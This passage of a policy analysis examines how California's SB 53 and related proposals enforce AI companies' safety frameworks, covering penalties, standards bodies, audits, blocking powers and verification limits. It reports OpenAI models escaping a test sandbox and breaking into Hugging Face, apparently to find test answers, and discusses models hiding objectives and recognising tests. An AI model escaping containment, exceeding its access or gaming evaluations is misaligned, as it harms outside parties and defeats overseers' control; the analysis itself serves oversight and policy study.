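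SB 53 was in force by then, and the Attorney General could investigate several possible violations. If Google did not evaluate a materially better model, it broke its framework. If Deep Think ran on a new or substantially modified frontier model, Google should have published a report on it by the day of release, so a report a week later would have been late. If the spokesperson's first answer was wrong, it might have been a misleading statement, unless it was reasonable and made in good faith.

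Google's internal records would probably settle most of these questions quickly, since they should show which model was running and when staff tested it. Without those records, Gallagher could only infer this from a benchmark score and the timing of the next release. That inference may justify an investigation, but it doesn't prove a violation. More precise wording in the framework would help clarify what "material" means, but outsiders still wouldn't know which model Google was using.

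### The intrusion at Hugging Face

A far more serious incident fell largely outside SB 53. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped the isolated test system and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, they carried out more than 17,000 automated actions. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI realized its own testing was the source.

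SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. Most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the intrusion caused none of these. The definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. It excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

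KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That is debatable, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of the company. Even if the exclusion didn't apply, the state would have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI, rather than just exploited a flaw in its systems, and that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. According to Pho, the state said the incident didn't meet the reporting threshold.

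A report to the state would not necessarily have informed the public, because the law exempts these reports from public records requests. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion voluntarily.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. But a company has to follow its framework even when it doesn't have to report an incident, so the Attorney General could still ask whether OpenAI broke its framework.

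Several AI safety experts thought it might have done, as Nolan reported that month in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026). They argued that the models appeared to have reached "Critical", the level at which the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development. A model can qualify in either of two ways:

- it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help;
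- it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading covered the incident. But he acknowledged that the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for disagreement, since the models might not have exploited the most severe kind of flaw. The second definition avoids that problem, but OpenAI could still dispute whether the attack was novel or whether Hugging Face was well defended. The company didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical.

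OpenAI would find it much harder to repeat its February argument about autonomy, because these models reportedly worked by themselves for days. Johnston said OpenAI should therefore have had the misalignment safeguards it had previously considered unnecessary. Even on OpenAI's own reading, a model with High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy needed those safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI might answer that testing a model doesn't count as deploying it.

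The Attorney General would first have to decide which document to enforce. OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May, and Nolan describes the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment. If the Frontier Governance Framework did not include the promise to halt, the state would have to show that the Preparedness Framework was also binding, or that OpenAI had misled the public about following it.

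OpenAI has since strengthened its monitoring. For its later model Astra, OpenAI said that it monitors for misalignment whenever the model acts as an agent, including during training and evaluation, and that its security staff can interrupt risky activity. This is much closer to what the critics wanted in February. OpenAI had said at the time that it was already working on better monitoring, so it is hard to know how much of the change the intrusion caused.

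### Powers outside the framework laws

On 3 August 2026, fifteen state attorneys general, none of them from California, New York or Illinois, wrote to OpenAI about the intrusion. They relied on general law, saying that the company might have broken state and federal laws, including consumer protection and data privacy laws (Office of the Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

They told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of material, including records of earlier intrusions, internal reviews and staff concerns about testing, and warned that a court could penalise it if it did not. They also demanded that it not punish whistleblowers, and asked it to stop testing its models' ability to carry out advanced hacking until it could show that it could run the tests safely.

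A company can't weaken these laws by editing its framework, so the attorneys general don't need to show that it broke a promise. But the laws may not fit the incident well. Consumer protection law mostly deals with unfair or deceptive treatment of customers, and the main victim was another company. Hacking laws usually require intent, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the intrusion. The letter didn't name a statute that OpenAI had violated.

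The attorneys general had good reason to worry about tests that OpenAI couldn't contain. But asking OpenAI to stop them was also risky, because without such tests a company may not discover that its model has reached a dangerous threshold.

California has similar options, because SB 53 leaves the state's other legal remedies intact. On 30 September Attorney General Rob Bonta said that his office was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic, including the Hugging Face incident, and called this "a top priority" (Cheng, 2026, *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic*). An investigation could involve SB 53, consumer law or both.

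As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have brought a public case under SB 53. New York's and Illinois's laws have not taken effect, so no state appears to have tested a framework in court. From January 2027, the California attorney general's office must publish a yearly summary of the whistleblower reports it has reviewed, and the Office of Emergency Services must do the same for critical safety incidents. Both will be anonymised, so they may show whether the state is receiving complaints, but not which companies the complaints concern.

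### What a $1 million penalty means

If the state did win a case, the penalty would depend on severity and could not exceed $1 million "per violation", under the section reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Gallagher compares this with the revenue of Anthropic, which was reportedly approaching an annual rate of $20 billion in early 2026. For a company of that size, the maximum for one violation is:

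$1 million ÷ $20 billion = 0.00005, or 0.005 percent of annual revenue.

The company would take in that much in about 26 minutes. For a person earning $80,000 a year, the equivalent fine would be $4. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be 600 times California's.

Whether the penalty deters a company depends partly on how much it would cost to keep the promise. Suppose the company has promised 200 hours of outside testing at $500 an hour. Skipping the tests would save $100,000 but risk a $1 million fine and bad publicity, so most companies would run them.

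A promise to delay a release, by contrast, can cost more to keep than the penalty for breaking it. The company takes in about $55 million a day, so if a new model would bring in a tenth of that, each day's delay would cost about $5.5 million in sales. A single maximum penalty would be less than the cost of five hours' delay. The penalty therefore deters a company less when a promise would cost it more to keep.

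These figures assume a single violation, but SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations. Suppose a company promised to filter every answer from its three models for biological weapons content, and then left the filter off for 30 days. During that time the models gave a million answers that the filter should have checked. The possible maximum varies enormously:

| What counts as a violation | Number | Maximum penalty | Share of $20 billion |
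|---|---|---|---|
| The broken promise | 1 | $1 million | 0.005% |
| Each model | 3 | $3 million | 0.015% |
| Each day | 30 | $30 million | 0.15% |
| Each model on each day | 90 | $90 million | 0.45% |
| Each unfiltered answer | 1,000,000 | $1 trillion | 5,000% |

A court would almost certainly reject the last method, if only because the US and California constitutions prohibit excessive fines. The others are arguable. Nolan's February article suggested that OpenAI's penalties could run into the millions, depending on the violation's severity and duration. But the statute mentions only severity, so the state would have to persuade a court to count each day separately. Other California laws also set penalties per violation, and courts have had to decide case by case what counts as a violation.

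This uncertainty gives companies another reason to promise less. A company that commits to twenty dated tests and named safeguards can violate its framework in at least twenty ways, while a company that promises only "appropriate safeguards" may be able to violate it in just one.

A court order could matter more than a fine. SB 53 provides for injunctions to protect whistleblowers, but doesn't mention injunctions against companies that break their frameworks. The Attorney General might be able to seek an injunction under California's unfair competition law, which allows courts to stop unlawful business practices. If that worked, a judge could order the company to turn its filter back on, or to withdraw the models until it did.

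## Whether standards and audits can supply what a framework leaves out

Governments required companies to write their own safety plans long before California required AI developers to do so. In the United States, meat processors, chemical plants and offshore oil operators must all write them. Their experience can help show what a vague framework might achieve and what people outside the company would have to add.

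### Safety plans in other industries

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer named this approach in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). Under management-based regulation, the regulator requires each factory to study its own hazards, choose its own precautions and document them. The regulator could instead require every factory to install the same scrubber, or limit the pollution that leaves the chimney and let each factory decide how to stay under the limit.

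Coglianese and Lazer argue that requiring companies to plan their own controls works best when the companies differ a lot and the regulator can't easily measure the result. If factories are all alike, one prescribed method will suit most of them, and if an inspector can measure what leaves the chimney, a limit is simpler. Food safety meets both conditions. Plants make very different products and nobody can test every package for bacteria, so American meat processors have to work out where contamination could occur in their own plants and set controls there. But people disagree about what good management is, and regulators may have to read the plans, inspect records and visit the factory floor to tell whether a company intends to follow its plan.

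Lori Bennear tested the approach in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), using toxic-chemical laws that 14 states adopted in the 1990s. The laws generally required a plant to study its use of these chemicals and plan how to reduce it, but not to carry out the plan. Bennear compared the change in chemical releases at plants under these laws with the change at plants elsewhere, using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. The laws cut releases by nearly 30 percent, although the effect faded after about six years.

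This is the best evidence that a framework with few commitments could do some good. Having to list every toxic chemical may help a plant manager discover unnoticed waste. Similarly, an AI company that has to write down how it would handle a dangerous model may realize that it doesn't know how. The fading is less encouraging, and perhaps means that plants made the cheap improvements first and then stopped. The plants also reported their own releases. In a later study of Massachusetts, Bennear found that up to about 40 percent of the apparent decline there could have come from plants dropping below the reporting threshold.

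*Deep Water* (2011), the report of the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster, describes serious failures in the oil spill response plan that BP filed before its well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. BP named a wildlife expert who had died years earlier and listed walruses among the animals at risk, though none live in the Gulf. The federal regulator approved the plan anyway. ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell had filed nearly identical plans, three of which also mentioned walruses.

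BP's plan left the company poorly prepared to deal with the oil, though it didn't cause the blowout. The plan also passed a stricter process than SB 53 provides, since no California official has to approve a framework.

AI resembles these industries in that companies know much more about the hazards than the state does, and regulators can't measure catastrophic risk directly. But unlike the pounds of chemicals that Bennear counted, the biological attacks that a framework prevented can't be counted, so no statistic would show it if frameworks stopped working after six years. AI companies also have less reason to act on what they learn from planning, because a filter that blocks dangerous answers costs money and annoys customers, while a factory that wastes less solvent saves money.

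There are also far fewer AI companies than factories. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* estimated that the federal rules Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would cover only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta. A competent agency could read five frameworks closely and argue with each company about its own. The case for letting companies decide what their frameworks contain therefore depends mostly on scientific uncertainty, and much less on differences among the companies.

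### Minimum content set by a regulator

The simplest remedy for a framework with three tiers and no safeguards would be for a regulator to list what every framework must contain, much as the EU code does for its signatories.

The level of detail matters a great deal to the "trust but verify" approach of Ziosi and colleagues, because an official can only verify what a company has stated. They list it among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. (People who worked on their Carnegie report are now well placed to influence that choice. One has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic, and Dean Ball of OpenAI was an adviser.)

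No California agency has the power to make rules about frameworks, so the state can't settle the question by regulation. The Attorney General could publish guidance on how much detail his office expects, and companies would probably take it seriously. But courts wouldn't have to follow that guidance, so a binding minimum would require a new statute.

Anthropic (2026) suggested requirements for companies' safety frameworks in its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals written mainly for the federal government. A company would have to name the models its safety framework covers and the officer accountable for it, and describe how it changes the framework. For biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research, it would also have to describe its evaluations, the standards it relies on and the "mitigations applied".

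The last item would require a company whose tiers carry no mitigations to disclose that it applies none. It would also be harder to satisfy for a company that lets a committee choose "appropriate" safeguards, because the company would have to list the safeguards it applies, not just those the committee *may* use. But describing a current safeguard, such as a filter, would not commit a company to keeping it.

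Anthropic would rely partly on other documents to supply what a framework leaves out. If a company released a model under materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar ability, it would have to publish a new report on the model. Every six months it would also have to publish an assessment of the risk that remained after its mitigations, with enough reasoning for a reader to reach a similar conclusion. These rules would still allow a company to weaken a filter if it disclosed the change.

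Anthropic's proposal would penalise breaches of a framework only indirectly. It would require companies to follow their frameworks, but its list of violations that carry civil penalties covers skipped evaluations, unpublished frameworks and unreported incidents, not breaches of the framework itself. Companies would have to certify their compliance each year and could be fined for a material misrepresentation. A company that broke its framework and admitted it might therefore owe nothing, whereas SB 53 penalises the breach directly. However, Anthropic would make fines rise with global revenue, which would fix much of the problem with a $1 million maximum.

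A company can supply every section a regulator requires without providing useful information. BP's oil spill response plan for the Gulf of Mexico included a section on wildlife because the regulator required one, but the section listed walruses, which don't live there. If a regulator asked AI companies only for "a description of mitigations", several might submit similar boilerplate. It would be harder to copy an answer if the regulator asked for the safeguards in use at each tier, the test each safeguard has to pass, and the date and result of the last test.

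### Standards written by an independent body

Financial accounting standards do more than require minimum content. An American company prepares its own accounts, but a private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission recognises those rules as authoritative, so a company can't count a loan as revenue just because its own policy allows it.

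A similar arrangement for AI would let someone other than the company decide what a Tier 3 model needs. The company could still test its models and sort them into tiers, but a standard might require a filter that had survived a certain kind of attack. ARI makes independent rule-setting a condition of any acceptable federal law. It argues that developers should contribute their expertise, but companies that might benefit from weak oversight "cannot write the rules that bind them".

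California considered something close to this in SB 813, one of two auditing bills that Newsom signed in September 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes the July version, which would have set up a seven-member commission to write standards. Two members would have come from businesses that develop or use AI. The others would have been an academic expert on AI safety, representatives of civil society and of workers, the president of the state accountancy board and the Attorney General.

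The commission would have written a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard". The first would have covered only what existing state law requires. For SB 53, it could have explained how much a company must write about its approach to mitigation, but it couldn't have added a duty to mitigate. Under the second, an auditor would have asked whether the company's safeguards were adequate and whether the remaining risk was appropriate given the possible harm. The company with bare tiers would probably have failed that test. The failure would have embarrassed the company, but it wouldn't have had to change anything, because the bill expressly avoided making anyone liable solely for falling short of a standard.

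According to the Governor of California, the baseline standards that Newsom's advisers recommended in November would bind all AI companies and come with independent testing during training, development and deployment. If the legislature agrees, a company could no longer answer every criticism of its safeguards by saying it had never promised any.

OpenAI, which called in August for a stronger SB 53, has also moved towards outside standards. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI supported both auditing bills and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements. Such requirements would attach duties to what a model can do, which risk tiers without safeguards fail to do. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the bills because it feared California would create its own regime while national and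 international standards were still developing.

The comparison with accounting makes AI seem readier for standards than it is, though. Accountants had long agreed on most of what a balance sheet should measure before anyone set up a standards board. AI researchers don't agree on how to measure whether a model would resist human control, so a board that wrote a standard for that now would be guessing. It could do better with narrower subjects, such as how to run and report a trial of whether a model helps novices, or how long an outside team must attack a filter before a company may describe the filter as tested.

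### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed a more flexible system in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Government would decide what results it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would write detailed rules and check that its clients followed them. Government would supervise the regulators and could take away their licences. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and Hadfield was one of the experts who advised on Newsom's November recommendations.)

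Private regulation is attractive because it can adapt quickly. A private regulator could change its rules on filters in a month, and competition would give it a reason to find cheaper ways of reaching the same level of safety. The company whose framework defines three tiers but attaches no safeguards to them would need a regulator that accepted a Tier 3 model without safeguards, and that regulator would be risking its licence.

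Competition among regulators also creates a risk that a company will pick whichever one asks the least of it. The same problem arises when companies choose who reviews their models, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping." Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigor of their public reasoning and, in high-stakes cases, assign the best ones to companies at random. It also suggests paying evaluators from a common fund.

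A field experiment on pollution audits suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked greatly affects whether they report truthfully. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, worked with the state regulator to assign auditors to some factories at random, pay them from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show which had the largest effect.

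Auditing AI would be harder than measuring smoke, but auditors would feel at least as much pressure to please their clients. The pressure would probably be greater in a market with five large customers, because an auditor that lost one might lose a fifth of its possible business.

California has so far taken only a small step towards licensing. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". No company has to hire one. In the same order, Newsom asked whether the state should require companies to have their frameworks independently verified, under standards that one of these organisations had judged adequate. That would give private verifiers considerable power, because they would judge both the standards and whether companies had met them.

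### Independent audits

The independent auditors who start work in Illinois in 2028 could at least check whether a company with bare tiers has given each model the right label. METR's reviews for Anthropic suggest what they might find. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR also reviewed the August report, this time with access to a private version and extensive other non-public data. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

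An early warning threshold works much like the boundary between two tiers. A framework made up entirely of tiers is useful only if the company puts its models in the right ones. METR's November review shows that an outsider can publicly question such a decision. But a judgment of "plausible" is much weaker than a finding that a company mislabelled its model. An Illinois auditor who reached the same view would still have to decide whether the company had substantially complied.

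The terms of an audit can matter as much as the auditor's skill. In October, METR published another review, covering a different part of the August report. METR described this review as "relatively lightweight" and based entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the document. The terms allowed Anthropic to redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but a company that disliked a review could have used the same terms to suppress it. By November, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything.

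In June Anthropic proposed that the law give evaluators more than METR had in October, including access to the company's most capable models, reasonable answers to their questions and freedom to publish almost anything that wasn't confidential. If a statute set those terms, evaluators would not have to negotiate them with the companies they were reviewing.

California may go further. *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports on a bill that would station independent auditors at the developers of the most advanced models. The bill, AB 1, was introduced on 7 December, and the state's Attorney General is a co-sponsor. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, examined it the next day in *RTFB* (2026), where he endorsed it and described it as SB 53 with "embedded evaluators and actual enforcement".

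An evaluator who works in the company's offices could find out in March that a filter was off, instead of reading about it the following January. She could also see whether the safety committee had seriously discussed safeguards before deciding that none was appropriate. But after years of working beside a company's staff, an evaluator may start to see things their way. Such evaluators are also in short supply. According to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do and what can go wrong.

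### Power to block a release

In most of these schemes, a company can release a model even if an auditor objects. In a June 2026 essay quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that don't meet high safety standards. He compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

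Under options Anthropic proposed the same month, an agency could act if a company hadn't published its required reports, if its evaluator was unqualified or compromised or lacked enough time or access, or if either the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe that current safeguards didn't prevent. The agency could fine the company, prohibit further releases until the company corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

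This remedy depends the least on what the company wrote in its framework. If a company put a model in Tier 3 and released it without safeguards, and an evaluator then found a significant risk of catastrophe, the company could not defend itself by showing that it had followed its framework.

The power to block releases is also dangerous, because a government might use it to punish a company it dislikes or keep a useful model off the market out of excessive caution. Anthropic's options for limiting this power include making the agency go to court, requiring equal treatment of models with similar abilities, and forbidding the agency to act on its own view of the risk. The last option would make the evaluator's finding decisive, which would give companies a much stronger reason to shop for a lenient evaluator.

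Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, was weaker than the company's June proposal. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would have needed no licence. In June, Anthropic had mentioned imminent risk as a reason for faster or provisional action, not as a condition for acting at all.

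Imminence would be very hard to prove for biological weapons. A model that helps amateurs raises the chance of an attack by an unknown person at an unknown date, and the government might have no evidence of an imminent attack until somebody was already growing a pathogen.

Critics objected even more to the bill's effect on state law. In June, Anthropic had written that Congress should override state laws only with a regime at least as strong as the toughest measures it was proposing, and only for specific functions such as testing for catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, on which it was based. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law. Anthropic responded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough"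 and promised to rewrite it.

A company considering a thin framework would have welcomed that trade, because it would have escaped some state requirements by accepting a federal blocking power that the government could rarely have used.

Another federal proposal would make government testing compulsory before release but give the testers no power to stop it. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) points out that a developer could also release its model if the government's testing centre, CAISI, missed the deadline. The requirement's effect would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to test models on time. A company that expected a bad result might benefit from submitting its model when the testers were busiest.

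California's November recommendations include the authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. A shutdown order could stop a model that was attacking other computers. It would help much less if the model's weights had already been stolen, which is one reason security promises are still needed alongside blocking powers.

### What an auditor could verify

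Most of these remedies assume that an expert with enough access can tell whether a model is safe. METR's October report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), gives good reason to doubt this. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk as low, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the safeguards or the training meant to give the models good aims.

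The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed. Access to this unpublished material helped the reviewers find weaknesses, but it didn't let them confirm that the models were safe.

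Auditors rarely meet claims like the ones under review. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company was "very unlikely", and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if it was wrong. Among the limitations, it listed the possibility that models recognised tests more often than it believed.

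In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) explain why more testing may not help. Tests of behaviour can show that a model has an ability, because the tester sees it used. But they can't rule out a hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing produces the same record as a model without one. They call a safety claim "fragile", even if it is true, when an independent party can't reproduce the check or the evidence isn't of a kind that could support the claim.

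Even without any deception, showing that something is absent takes a lot of evidence. Suppose an auditor makes 300 independent attempts to get past a filter and all of them fail. She can be 95 percent confident that such attempts succeed less than about 1 percent of the time, because if the true rate were 1 percent, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

If attacks succeeded at a rate just under 1 percent, real attackers who made 10,000 attempts would still succeed nearly 100 times. To get the upper limit on that rate down to one in a million, a tester would need about 3 million failed attacks in a row. She would also have to assume that real attackers try the same sorts of things as she did.

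Seth and Sankarapu rate 21 laws, policies and other instruments by comparing the access their safety claims seem to require with the access independent testers usually have. They put SB 53 in their worst category and Article 55 of the EU's AI Act in the middle one. SB 53's rating is harsh because the law doesn't require a company to prove that its models have no hidden objectives. The rating is also based on the access testers typically had in 2024 and 2025, before METR's November review. It is better read as a warning about how much an auditor's sign-off could establish than as evidence of a defect in the statute.

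Audits that look inside the model might eventually help. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, which caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. But if only one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, a million answers would include 100 deceptive ones and produce about 10,000 false alarms. The experiments also required access to the model's weights and internal activity, which independent testers don't usually get. Seth and Sankarapu accept that these methods aren't mature enough to close the gap by themselves.

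An audit can still verify a good deal, depending on what the company has claimed. The claims in this table are invented.

| Claim | What the auditor would examine | What she could establish |
|---|---|---|
| "The committee approved the release in writing." | The signed approval and its date | Whether it happened |
| "A filter screens every answer for biological weapons content." | Logs, software settings and test requests | Whether the filter was running, with high confidence |
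| "The filter stops attackers without expert knowledge." | Attempts to get past it | That it fails, if an attempt succeeds; otherwise a rough limit on how often |
| "The model is in Tier 2, not Tier 3." | Capability tests and trials with novices | That the label is too low, if the model shows Tier 3 ability; otherwise only that nobody has found it |
| "The model has no hidden objectives." | Behaviour and, with enough access, internal activity | Very little at present |

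Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people who talk about verifying and auditing AI companies are "putting the cart before the horse". Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Good scores on existing tests may only mean that a model learned in training how to do well on them.

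Her objection is strongest for loss of control and weakest for ordinary safeguards such as filters and access controls, which auditors could check now if companies named them. A framework that consists only of tiers names no such safeguards. Its main claim is that a model doesn't belong in a higher tier, which testing can't fully confirm.
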